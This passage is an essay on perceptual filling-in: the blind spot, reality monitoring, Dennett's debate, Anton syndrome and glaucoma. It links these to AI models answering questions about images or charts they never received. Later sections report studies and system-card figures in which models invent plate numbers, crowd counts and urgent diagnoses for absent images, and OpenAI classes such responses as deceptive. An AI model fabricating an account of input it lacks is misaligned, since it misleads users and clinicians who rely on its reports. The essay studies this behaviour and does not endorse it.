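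When both patches appeared at the point of gaze in the dark, people picked the continuous one in 56.6% of trials, barely better than guessing. At 4 and 8 degrees from that point, they were right about 95% and 97% of the time. Yet when a patch with a crossed middle appeared at the centre and a continuous one at the side, people judged the central patch to be the continuous one in 64.4% of trials with the side patch at 4 degrees, and in 68.1% with it at 8 degrees. They did this even though they could see the side patch properly and should have relied on it.

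In a second experiment, with nine people, the researchers measured which patch people trusted separately from how it looked to them. People first chose which of the two patches to judge and then said whether it was continuous. In the dark, they chose a central patch with a crossed middle over a continuous one at the side in 73% to 79% of trials. When they judged such a central patch, they called it continuous 90% of the time.

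People showed the same preference in daylight, when the fovea works well, so it need not be a preference for filled-in content. With two continuous patches, one central and one at 4 degrees, they picked the central one as continuous in 82.5% of trials in the light and 70.9% in the dark. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* likewise reports that people trust central vision more even when they perform equally well at the side. The lower figure in the dark does not establish that people partly discount the filled-in centre, because the preference for a patch at 4 degrees over one at 8 degrees fell by about as much, from 73.7% to 63.1%, and neither of those patches needs filling in. The experiment therefore shows that people keep their sensible daytime habit of trusting central vision more when the reason for it has gone, rather than that they place special trust in filled-in content.

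Gloriani and Schütz point to an earlier study of visual search in which darkness changed people's eye movements much as it would change those of an ideal searcher that took the central gap into account. They suggest that the gap may affect where people look without affecting their judgements. They also allow for the simpler explanation that people searching a scene see the same things at the centre and at the side and can learn which view to trust, whereas people in Gloriani and Schütz's experiment could not.

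Men and Schütz (2026), in *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, repeated the test with a cleaner measure of confidence. The 18 participants judged each patch as it appeared and then said which of the two judgements they were surer of. In the dark, they called a central patch with a crossed middle continuous 88.6% of the time. Their overall accuracy at the centre was 54.3%, which implies that they called about 97% of the truly continuous central patches continuous. The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.886, or about 1.1. So "it was continuous" from someone looking straight at a patch in the dark is about as weak a piece of evidence as "I had it" from the poor model in the contract example.

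Their confidence did not reflect this. Across all the conditions that relied on rods, people were right about 54% of the time at the centre and 92% at the side. Yet when a crossed patch appeared at the centre and a continuous one at the side, they were more confident in the central judgement in about 62% of trials. When the crossed patch was at the side, they had no reliable preference. The results were similar in brighter, twilight-like conditions with patterns that only rods could detect, although Men and Schütz caution that ordinary twilight stimulates both rods and cones.

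They consider several causes, including the daytime habit, a general preference for filled-in content like the one at the blind spot, and consistency. People called nearly every central patch continuous, and repeating an answer may itself make people confident. That last possibility seems to me especially troublesome for anyone who wants to use confidence as a check, because it would raise confidence in answers that never vary and so carry no evidence.

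### Noticing that something is missing

Both of these gaps are in the eye. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2025), in *Confidence in auditory perceptual completion*, studied a gap in the outside world that people also fail to notice, a break in a tone. When a burst of noise covers the break, listeners usually hear the tone continue through it. The noise must contain frequencies close to the tone's, or listeners will hear the break.

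In the second of the two experiments, 20 listeners judged whether tones were continuous. When masking noise covered the middle of the tone, they called an unbroken tone continuous about 91% of the time and a broken one continuous about 87% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so their judgement was almost no evidence that the tone was unbroken. With noise at the other pitch, the figures were about 94% and 2%, a ratio of about 41, so the same people's judgements of the same tones were strong evidence. The researchers had played the listeners labelled examples beforehand, including broken tones under masking noise, but this didn't help them recognise a completion.

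Listeners, however, were surer of their judgement of an unbroken tone they could hear properly than of a broken tone under masking noise in 60.3% of trials. This was a small preference for the more reliable signal, whereas people at the blind spot favoured the less reliable, filled-in one. Baykan and colleagues suggest that completions of gaps in the eye may contain less noise or come from more automatic processes.

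People become much more cautious when they can see that something is missing. In *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, 55 people did a version of the continuity task with short lines. Some lines had a gap in the middle, some had the middle covered by a disc, and some were illusory lines that people saw only because they seemed to cut across two black discs. People called the illusory line continuous 82% of the time, so they were clearly completing it. Yet in about nine comparisons out of ten, they were more confident about a fully visible line than about the illusory one, and they were no more confident about the illusory line than about one with an open gap.

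A visible cover helps only if people think about what it might hide. The same paper describes earlier work in which people estimated how many objects a partly covered scene contained. They underestimated the number behind the cover, but were as confident as they were about uncovered scenes. They could see the cover, but apparently didn't consider that it might hide whole objects.

### How people tell perception from imagination

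Reality monitoring is the process of telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the classic account of how people do this for memories in 1981. They proposed that people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory doesn't include a record of where it came from. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to retain more traces of the mental work that produced them. People compare a memory with what is typical of each kind, and they can also consider whether the event was plausible.

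Filled-in stripes would seem real by both of Johnson and Raye's main clues, because they have a colour, a direction and a place in the scene, and the person makes no noticeable effort to produce them. But Johnson and Raye's account concerns memory, and at the blind spot the person is still looking when the question of what is real arises. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* uses a separate term, reality testing, for telling real from imagined content in present perception.

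In the best-known experiment of that kind, from 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. All of them thought they were imagining the pictures. The experiment is hard to repeat many times with the same person, because anyone who realises that real pictures may appear starts looking for them.

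Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing each person only once. They asked people online to imagine a tilted striped pattern while watching flickering noise, and to rate how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a real pattern faded in until it was barely detectable. It had either the tilt the person was imagining or the opposite one. After rating vividness again, people said whether a real pattern had been on the screen. The analysis covered 272 people.

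The researchers compared three models. Let *X* be the strength of the signal from the eyes and *V* the strength of the imagery. In the first model, people keep the two apart and judge a pattern real when *X* exceeds some threshold *T*. In the second, based on Perky's result, they subtract what they are imagining, so imagery makes a matching real pattern harder to accept. In the third, the two add up, and people judge a pattern real when

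*V* + *aX* > *T*

where *a* is a weight on the signal from the eyes. On this model, people have no separate access to *V* and *X*, only to the total.

The results fit the third model. Of the people who were imagining the same tilt as the real pattern, 41% said it was real, compared with 25% of those imagining the opposite tilt. In the first group, people who judged the pattern real rated their imagery as more vivid, averaging 3.1 against 2.2 for the rest. They may have rated the real pattern by mistake, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which no pattern ever appeared. About 40 of the 339 people in the analysis still reported a real pattern, and they too had rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did.

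In the first experiment, people whose imagery had been more vivid on the earlier trials were more likely to dismiss a matching real pattern as imagined. With a single fixed threshold, they should have been less likely to do so, because strong imagery would have added to the real signal. The finding would make sense if people with vivid imagery need a stronger signal before they call something real, and Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that thresholds shift with circumstances. Perky's subjects, for instance, lived at a time when few people would have expected a hidden projector.

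Using strength as the test also faces an old objection. David Hume held that people take vivid appearances as real and fainter ones as imaginary, and his contemporary Thomas Reid thought the idea was nonsense. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper on how imagining and seeing interfere with each other, argues that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and they can often summon an image or move it around, which they can't do with what they see. The paper therefore uses "strength" for a combination of vividness, plausibility, control and anything else that separates imagining from seeing.

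Filled-in stripes also pass under that broader definition. They are plausible because they match their surroundings, and nobody can move them at will. In the formula, *X* is zero in the middle of the blind spot, so all the strength there comes from the completion. If that strength exceeds *T*, the person takes the stripes as seen. This is an extrapolation, since Dijkstra and Fleming tested deliberate imagery, not filling-in. But a test of strength would explain why people accept completions at the blind spot so readily and, if those completions also contain less noise, why they might even prefer them. It would not by itself explain why people distrust an illusory line that they clearly see as continuous. In that case, a visible sign that something is missing seems either to raise the threshold or to count separately from strength.

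People may also have had little need to distinguish what they filled in from what they saw. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, point out that imagination is useful because it lets people simulate situations other than the one they are in, but they risk mistaking the simulation for reality. Filling-in, by contrast, is a guess about the situation the person is in. The guess is usually right, and when both eyes are open, the other eye normally sees what falls in the blind spot.

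If people judge by strength, asking how sure they are may not help, because a strong completion could also produce high confidence. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) added confidence ratings to the task to test whether people have insight into their mistakes about imagined patterns. As the title indicates, the ratings did not separate what people had imagined from what had been on the screen.

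## Recordings from the visual cortex and clinical cases

If people decide what is real by the strength of a signal, the brain must produce some signal for the middle of the blind spot. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that no such signal is needed, because a person will still see an unbroken surface if the brain leaves the gap empty and ignores it.

### Dennett's argument

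Dennett (1992) argues in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* that a representation doesn't have to share the properties of the thing it represents. A sentence about the moon's orbit represents continuous motion, but the sentence doesn't move. Similarly, a photographic slide has dye at every point of a blue sky, and a bitmap stores a number for every pixel of it, but a colour-by-numbers drawing has one number for the whole sky. A program could use that number to look up the colour of any part of the sky without anyone colouring it in. So seeing a uniform blue wall doesn't imply that a person's brain has a separate signal for blue at each point of the wall.

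Dennett's most vivid example is wallpaper covered in identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Only the centre of vision is sharp enough to tell a portrait from a Marilyn-shaped blob, and nobody looks directly at every portrait. Yet people see a wall of Marilyns, not a few Marilyns surrounded by blobs. Dennett thinks the brain almost certainly identifies one or a few, gets no evidence that the rest are different, and labels the whole region "more Marilyns" without drawing any of them.

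Dennett explains the blind spot in the same way. The label for the surrounding surface already covers the region where the blind spot falls. That region provides no evidence against the label, and no part of the visual system has developed a need for input from that patch of retina, because none has ever received any. Dennett says that talk of filling in "mistakes the omission of a representation of absence for the representation of presence".

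Ignoring a gap and filling it with invented content call for different checks. A model that summarises seventeen pages as if they were the whole contract may have ignored the gap. It has made nothing up, so there is no false sentence to catch, and someone has to compare the pages that arrived with the pages that should have. If a model instead invents a notice period of thirty days, the user can check that figure against the paper copy, and a researcher can look inside the model for traces of how it produced the figure.

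### Replies to Dennett

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran replied to Dennett in a chapter titled *Filling in: Why Dennett is Wrong*. They start from a point Dennett would accept, that people greatly overestimate how much they see sharply. The sharp area is about as large as a thumbnail at arm's length. They disagree with him about what the brain does about the rest of the visual field.

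Much of the case against Dennett rests on demonstrations like the wallpaper of yellow rings, in which people see a solid yellow disk in place of one ring. The label "more rings" would not produce that disk. The completion evidently depends on what borders the gap, so the visual system must work something out for that place. But this refutes only the version of Dennett's account in which the brain labels the gap as more of the wallpaper pattern. Since yellow surrounds the ring's hole, the brain could still label the inside "yellow" without producing a signal for each point in it.

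Ramachandran had also worked with the psychologist Richard Gregory to create temporary scotomas, or patches of lost vision, in people with normal sight. In *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision* (1991), they showed people a grey square on a background of twinkling dots. After about five seconds of steady looking, the square faded and the twinkling spread across it. People then went on seeing twinkling where the square had been. This looks like a trace of an active process, since ignoring a gap should leave no trace. Hardage and Tyler later weakened this inference by showing that the spread and the lingering twinkle depend on different sizes and timings, and so probably have different causes.

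Ramachandran and Hirstein point out in *Three Laws of Qualia* that experience is irrevocable, in that nobody can simply decide to see a sunset as green. Someone who has drawn a shape on a card knows that it is there, but still sees plain background when the shape falls in the blind spot. If seeing the background were only a judgement, we would expect better information to change it. Dennett could fairly answer that the visual system makes the judgement without access to what the person knows, as seems to happen in many illusions.

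Dennett replied in 1993 by proposing a test. If the brain supplies the detail, he wrote, "it would have to be there to explain some effect". People's reports of what they see can't serve as that effect, because both accounts predict the same reports.

Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) took up the test in *Finding out about filling-in*. They accept Dennett's conceptual point and reject what they call analytic isomorphism, the doctrine that an explanation of seeing must end at a stage in the brain where activity has the same layout as the experience. They find two different proposals in his account of the blind spot. One is that the brain has no representation of the region and ignores the lack. The other is that the brain attaches a label to the region, which is a representation. Neither proposal follows from the conceptual point, so experiments have to decide whether either is true.

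They think experiments on brightness have gone against him. Paradiso and Nakayama flashed a bright disk for 16 milliseconds and followed it with a pattern of thin lines. When the lines came 50 to 100 milliseconds later, the middle of the disk looked much darker. After 100 milliseconds they had little effect. The further the lines were from the disk's edge, the later they had to come to darken it most. This fits a signal that starts at the edge and travels inwards at about 7 to 9 milliseconds per degree until a new contour blocks it. Attaching a label to the whole disk at once should not take longer for a larger disk. If brightness spread into the blind spot at the same speed, it would reach the middle in about 20 milliseconds, far too fast for anyone to see it happen, but the experiment did not test the blind spot.

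Murakami tested this using the motion aftereffect. After people watch something move in one direction for a while, still objects appear to drift the other way. Murakami had people look with one eye at motion that filled in across the blind spot, then tested the same place in the visual field through the other eye, and they saw the aftereffect there. Motion that no receptor had detected affected the visual system as real motion does, which is the kind of effect Dennett had asked for.

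An earlier experiment with tilted stripes found the opposite. Looking at tilted stripes makes upright ones appear to lean the other way, but Cumming and Friend found that the part of a striped pattern people had completed across the blind spot did not seem to add to this effect. Pessoa and colleagues reply that the completion may happen at a later stage than the one that produces the tilt effect. That may be right, but it means that a negative result hardly supports Dennett, even though a positive one counts against him. Murakami's result is still good evidence that completion has effects of its own, though it doesn't show that the brain lays the motion out point by point.

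### Cells that respond at the blind spot

Recordings from single cells bear on the dispute more directly. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each of its cells has a receptive field, the part of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the cell's activity. In each half of the brain, one small region of V1 corresponds to the blind spot of the eye on the opposite side. Cells in that region still get direct input from the eye on the same side. If researchers cover that eye, the region gets no direct input from either eye, so any response must come through other cells.

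In 1992, Fiorani and colleagues recorded from cells in the region of monkeys' visual cortex that corresponds to the blind spot. About 20% of the cells responded, even though the blind spot has no receptors. Some of these, which the team called completion neurons, responded when a bar longer than the blind spot swept across it, but poorly or not at all to a bar that stayed on one side. Pessoa and colleagues object that the monkeys were under anaesthesia, so they were not perceiving anything. Being awake changes the responses of many visual cells, and activity in an anaesthetised animal may have little to do with what an alert one sees.

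Komatsu, Kinoshita and Murakami (2000) also found V1 cells that responded to stimuli large enough to cover the blind spot and cause filling-in. The cells lay mostly in the deep layers, especially layer 6. They tended to prefer fairly large stimuli and to have very large receptive fields that extended beyond the blind spot, so they might have been responding only to the visible surroundings.

Matsumoto and Komatsu (2005), in *Neural Responses in the Macaque V1 to Bar Stimuli With Various Lengths*, kept one end of a bar fixed outside the blind spot and varied the position of the other end while monkeys kept their eyes on a point. Human volunteers judged the length of similar bars. As long as the far end lay inside the blind spot, the bar looked the same length to them however far in it reached. Once the end came out on the other side, they saw a complete bar that suddenly looked much longer.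 Some of the monkeys' cells became much more active at the same point, although only slightly more of the bar was now reaching the retina. The jump in activity was larger than adding up the visible parts would predict. Because it occurred at the point where the bar suddenly looked longer, it ties the cells to what people see more closely than the earlier recordings do, though the reports came from humans and the recordings from monkeys.

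Azzi, Gattass and colleagues (*Precise visuotopic organization of the blind spot representation in primate V1*, 2015) tested whether these responses reflect the stimulus's position. They made 781 recordings from four anaesthetised capuchin monkeys, using a bar 30 degrees long that moved in eight directions. They also flashed squares half a degree wide, small enough to fall wholly inside the blind spot. In one monkey, seven electrodes lay inside the blind-spot region of V1 or on its border. With these electrodes, they could map 72 receptive fields using the bar but only two using the squares.

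The receptive fields mapped through the blind eye lay in almost the same places as those mapped for the same cells through the other eye. As the electrode moved across the cortex in steps of 0.3 millimetres, the fields moved across the blind spot in order. Their positions were slightly, but not significantly, less precise there than elsewhere. This ordered movement is hard to reconcile with a single label for the whole region. It looks more like Dennett's bitmap, though a blurred one that covers only some of the cells. Baek, Cha and Chong (2012) regard the question as settled, and write that the brain represents filled-in content rather than merely noting it.

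Brain scans of people complicate this. *Highly accurate retinotopic maps of the physiological blind spot* describes an experiment in which volunteers watched bars cross the blind spot during functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. None said the bars seemed to split in two, yet the scans showed no response in the part of V1 that corresponds to the blind spot, consistent with an earlier study. The paper suggests that filling-in probably arises in areas beyond V1, although it did not measure how much filling-in the volunteers experienced.

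The scans and the monkey recordings may not conflict. Each point in a scan averages over a very large number of cells, so a response from a minority of them, mostly in the deep layers, could easily be too small to show. The human results are also mixed. Jamal and Dilks patched one eye of normal adults, which deprives the V1 region for the other eye's blind spot of its direct input, and reported striking changes in that region within minutes. The safest conclusion is that some cells in monkeys actively represent something at the blind spot, so the brain doesn't just ignore the gap. How much these cells contribute to what a person sees is still unclear.

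### A mark of the missing signal

The second premise of the argument about models, that a completion is the same to the system as real input, is false at a monkey's blind spot. Azzi and colleagues found that receptive fields inside the blind spot were larger than those outside it, and that cells there responded more strongly through the other eye. They found no difference in how selective the cells were for a bar's tilt or direction of movement. A researcher could therefore use these recordings to tell which responses came from completion, though the cells' preferences for tilt or direction would help little.

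The rest of the brain may not be able to use a difference that researchers can find. Azzi's team worked out the size of each receptive field from many sweeps of a bar, and compared the same cells through both eyes, but later areas of the brain receive only the cells' current activity. A weak response could mean that the bar lies across the blind spot, or only that the bar is faint.

The pattern of activity across the layers of V1 is a better candidate for a mark of completion. Direct signals from the eyes arrive in a middle layer. When the eye that normally supplies the blind-spot region is shut, that layer should get no direct input there, while some cells in the deep layers are active. Activity in the deep layers with none in the middle layer would mark completion as it happens. None of these experiments tested whether any other brain area uses this pattern.

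The difference between cells' responses to a hole and to real texture sometimes fades. De Weerd and colleagues showed awake monkeys a texture with a hole in it and recorded from V2 and V3, the visual areas that follow V1. At first, cells whose receptive fields lay over the hole responded less than they did to the same texture without a hole. Over several seconds, their activity rose to about the level the unbroken texture produced. People looking at such textures reported that the hole filled in over a similar time, and larger holes took longer.

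According to *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, filling-in at the blind spot is continuous while a person looks with one eye. The person therefore never sees the gap and can't compare it with the completed view. And because the other eye usually covers the gap, the brain has little chance to learn what a signal marking filled-in content means. That could be why people choosing between patches don't avoid the filled-in one and even lean towards it.

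### Anton syndrome

Dennett compares the blind spot to anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own disability. He says everyone has a tiny amount of it, because nobody normally notices that their blind spots send nothing. Dennett calls the processes that register missing input "complainers". He thinks a healthy brain never had any for the blind spot, whereas pathological cases can arise when an injury destroys the complainers that would have registered a loss elsewhere.

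Anton syndrome is the extreme case in vision. People with it have gone blind, usually because strokes or other injuries damaged the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, but they insist that they can see. The syndrome is named after the neurologist Gabriel Anton, who in the 1890s described patients unaware of their deficits. A patient may describe a doctor's clothes, get them wrong, and walk into the furniture. When someone points out the mistakes, the patient may blame poor light or missing glasses.

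At the blind spot, the visual system can extend stripes from the surroundings. Someone with no vision at all has no visible surroundings to extend, so anything they describe must come from memory, hearing, touch or expectation. This resembles a model describing a photograph nobody attached, while filling-in at the blind spot is closer to a model describing a contract with three pages missing.

The distinction between ignoring and inventing applies here too. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995) described a woman whose visual imagery survived the destruction of nearly all her primary visual cortex, and suggested that she mistook her mental images for sight. If so, she had something picture-like to report. Another patient might have no visual experience but be unable to register its absence, and might answer questions about the room with whatever seems likely. Both would say "I can see you",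 and a doctor at the bedside would have trouble telling which one had images.

A case report of one well-examined patient is enough to show that a person can sincerely claim to see while blind. In the terms of the contract example, such a patient shows that *f*, the rate of saying "I had it" when the input was missing, is not always zero. But case reports can't establish the rate, because doctors write up striking patients and rarely count the blind patients who said at once that they were blind. Strokes also seldom damage only the visual cortex, so confusion, poor memory or damage elsewhere may explain part of a patient's denial of blindness.

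### Unnoticed loss in glaucoma

Glaucoma is a better test of Dennett's explanation. It damages the optic nerve, usually slowly, and takes away patches of vision. The brain received signals from those areas for decades, and the disease has not destroyed the visual cortex. If people overlook the blind spot only because no signal ever came from it, people with glaucoma should notice their losses.

In *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, Crabb and colleagues (2013) asked 50 glaucoma patients which of a set of altered photographs best matched their own vision. None chose a picture with black patches or a black tunnel around a clear centre, although leaflets about the disease often illustrate it with such a tunnel. 54% chose a picture with blurred parts, 16% chose one with missing parts, and 26% said they were unaware of any loss.

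The study included only 50 people, so the true share of such patients who are unaware could be anywhere from about 15% to 40%, and up to 7% might see black areas even though none in this group did. These patients had already been diagnosed, which gave them good reason to look for gaps, so people with undiagnosed glaucoma are probably unaware more often. Choosing from a set of pictures shows only which one was closest to what a patient saw, so "blurred" may stand for an experience that no photograph captures.

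The result suggests that people don't necessarily notice when input they used to receive stops. When the loss is slow, they have no sharp change to remember, and each eye can supply what the other misses. Pessoa and colleagues also mention a 1969 report that patients with damaged retinas filled in their scotomas instantly, so those patients would not have seen a hole even when they first looked.

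People discover such gaps mostly through eye movements, because a gap in the retina moves with the eyes and can make an object vanish or suddenly appear. Objects can also vanish in the ordinary blind spot. Ramachandran and Gregory repeat the story that King Charles II used his blind spot to "decapitate" his courtiers, by looking a little to one side so that their heads disappeared. But eye movements also help to conceal a gap, because people usually see in the next glance what they missed in the last. A person is likely to notice the gap only if they remember what was there and wonder where it went.

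An eye test can find a gap in vision that the patient hasn't noticed. The patient looks steadily at a point and presses a button whenever a small light appears somewhere in the field. The machine records every light, so it can map where the patient fails to respond. The lights are small because the visual system can infer the middle of a long bar that crosses the gap, but nothing around a single small light predicts that it is there. For much the same reason, Azzi's long bar produced many responses in the blind-spot region, while the flashed squares produced almost none. A question about the contract can work in the same way if it asks for a detail that can't be guessed from the other seventeen pages.

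## Experiments that withhold an input from a model

Asking for a car's licence plate number is a good test of whether a model received a photograph, because the number can't be worked out from the rest of the scene. Asadi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to read the plate in a photograph they hadn't attached. Its answer was a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When they asked it to estimate the size of a crowd, again without a picture, its answer was that there were ninety-eight people in the image.

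### Questions about images that nobody attached

Both questions come from Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions that the researchers built to measure how often models do this. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays and retinal scans to circuit diagrams, newspapers and satellite views. The models received only the text and were not told that an image was missing. A few questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, could be read as general questions, so the researchers added an instruction to answer from the image.

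Their definition counts a description of an absent image as a mirage only if it neither expresses uncertainty nor treats the image as hypothetical. The mirage rate is a cruder measure, the share of answers in which GPT-5 found no mention of a missing image and no lack of confidence. An empty reply could therefore count as a mirage although it describes nothing, and an invented scan might not count because the answer included the word "possibly". The first error raises the rate and the second lowers it, and it is unclear how far they cancel out.

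The models whose mirage rate averaged more than 60% included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then added a line like those common in tests of image understanding, telling the model to base its statements "on the visual evidence in the data". With this line, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Such instructions tend to improve accuracy when there is an image, but they falsely imply that there is one when the model has received none.

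The line "Number of attachments: 1" is a more direct assurance, and it imitates the notes some software adds when a user uploads a file. Models reported that an image was missing more often in chat apps than through developer interfaces. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have guardrails against mirages. With the attachment line added, models in the apps reported missing images about as rarely as they did through the developer interfaces. Software that wrote "20 pages attached" above seventeen pages of the contract might mislead a model in the same way.

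Models often invent conflicting details about the same missing image. GPT-5 said that a non-existent microscope slide showed kidney tissue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro said that the same non-existent newspaper was in Spanish at one setting and in Chinese at another. A model with no image has only the question to go on, and many answers fit it equally well. A suspicious user could therefore ask again in a new conversation and compare the replies.

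That check fails if the model keeps inventing the same thing, and in medicine its inventions may be biased toward disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a "final diagnosis" 200 times for each of five kinds of missing image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The most common diseases included ones that need urgent attention, such as melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack.

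The prompt stated that there was one attachment and asked for a diagnosis, both of which push a model towards naming a disease. The experiment also covered only one model. Models can invent reassuring findings too. When asked about a chest X-ray that did not exist, GPT-5 reported clear lungs and no acute abnormality.

### Asking the model to guess

Models also do surprisingly well without images on benchmarks that are supposed to test vision. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and then without the images or videos. Their "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without the images or videos as a percentage of its accuracy with them. On average, models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

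Some of these correct answers are luck, since one of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get about half of them right. Most of the rest are multiple choice, and the prompts included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that detected the missing image had no permitted way to report it, so these scores are poor evidence of how often models fill in an image unprompted.

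Luck can't explain all the correct answers that models give without an image, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. To measure the effect, researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so their lower scores reflect the benchmark more than their skill.

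The researchers also tested the effect of telling the model that the image is missing. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks with the images removed. One prompt was the same as if the image were there. The other added that the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

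Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model works in two different ways. They suggest that when it behaves as if an image exists, it constructs a plausible picture, drawing on hidden patterns in the questions. When it treats its answer as a guess, it reasons more conservatively from what the text states. If so, a mirage can help the model choose an answer, because the made-up picture carries information about which answer is likely.

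The experiment can't establish this, because the extra sentence combined a notice that the image was missing, an instruction to guess, and a request for a reason. An instruction to guess may just make a model try less hard. Researchers could separate these effects by telling the model that the image is missing without asking for a guess, and asking for a guess when the image is present.

Even so, the drop in accuracy is some evidence that GPT-5.1 does not normally take the missing image into account when it answers. If it had already been treating the image as missing, a sentence saying so should have made little difference by itself. The model may still register the absence internally.

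### Comparing answers with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues use the same comparison to repair benchmarks. Their procedure, B-Clean, asks every model in a comparison all the questions without images and throws out each question that any of them answers correctly. The models then take the remaining questions with images. Three models and three benchmarks gave these results:

| Benchmark | Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Correct with images after B-Clean |
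|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
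| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

These figures do not fully support one of the paper's main claims, that models' accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. The claim may be based on figures from a separate run, but Gemini-3-Pro evidently relied on images more than the claim suggests.

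B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions in each benchmark, but that share overstates the benchmarks' flaws because the procedure also removes questions that a model got right by luck. MicroVQA's questions have up to five options. If each had five and three models guessed at random, at least one model would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would remove nearly half of them even if the benchmark were perfect.

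Cleaning a benchmark this way also biases the questions that remain, because it removes those whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one. That would explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. The procedure can still be used to compare a fixed set of models, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did switch places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

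A companion study of heart diagnosis applies the comparison while a system is in use. A controlling program sends several specialised models the original question, reworded versions of it, and the question without the image. If a model gives much the same answer without the image, the program treats that answer as ungrounded. Asadi and colleagues report that the individual models produced mirages about as often as the leading general models, but the whole system produced none and lost no diagnostic accuracy.

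Comparing a model's answers with and without an image does not depend on what the model says about itself. Software that can withhold an image can usually also check whether one was attached, which is simpler. The comparison is more useful when a file was attached but the model ignored it or received a blank or corrupted version. Its weakness is that some answers should be the same with or without the image. A model may answer "normal" both when it receives a normal scan and when it receives none, and an image will make no difference if the wording of the question gives away the answer.

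### Rewarding models for admitting the gap

Developers can also train models to say that something is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, describes how OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that nobody could remove. In others, the search tool was switched off or returned errors. In a third group, OpenAI had deleted something important from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

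OpenAI removed the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and put the questions to two of its reasoning models. It classed 87% of the responses from o3, the earlier model, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5. On questions that needed a web search when the search tool was broken, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for the GPT-5 model.

The training and the tests covered nearly the same situations, so a large improvement is unsurprising. GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that are ambiguous, badly posed or unanswerable. It declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. Admitting that a chart is missing may therefore be a fairly narrow skill that doesn't extend to every kind of missing information.

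The 9% figure is still evidence against the strongest form of the argument from indistinguishability. Removing the image entirely makes a large difference to what the model receives, and a model that answers most chart questions with the chart but declines most of them without it must be responding to that difference. This suggests that o3's 87% comes more from habit than from missing information.

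Habits can also come back. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 four months later, reports the test separately for strict and lenient output requirements:

| Missing-chart test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

Both models did worse than GPT-5. OpenAI may have changed how it scored the test by then, so the increase from 9% to 34% is uncertain, but the two models in this table took the same test.

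OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's higher rate partly to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of reporting that it had no chart. This explanation is somewhat convincing, because an integer can't express "there is no chart".

The explanation accounts for only part of the increase. GPT-5.1 answered no more often under the same strict requirements than under the lenient ones, so a model can break the format when it has nothing to base an answer on. GPT-5.2 was also 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 even under lenient requirements. Developers can at least remove the conflict by allowing a reply such as "no image" in any format their software has to read.

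### Whether "deception" is the right word

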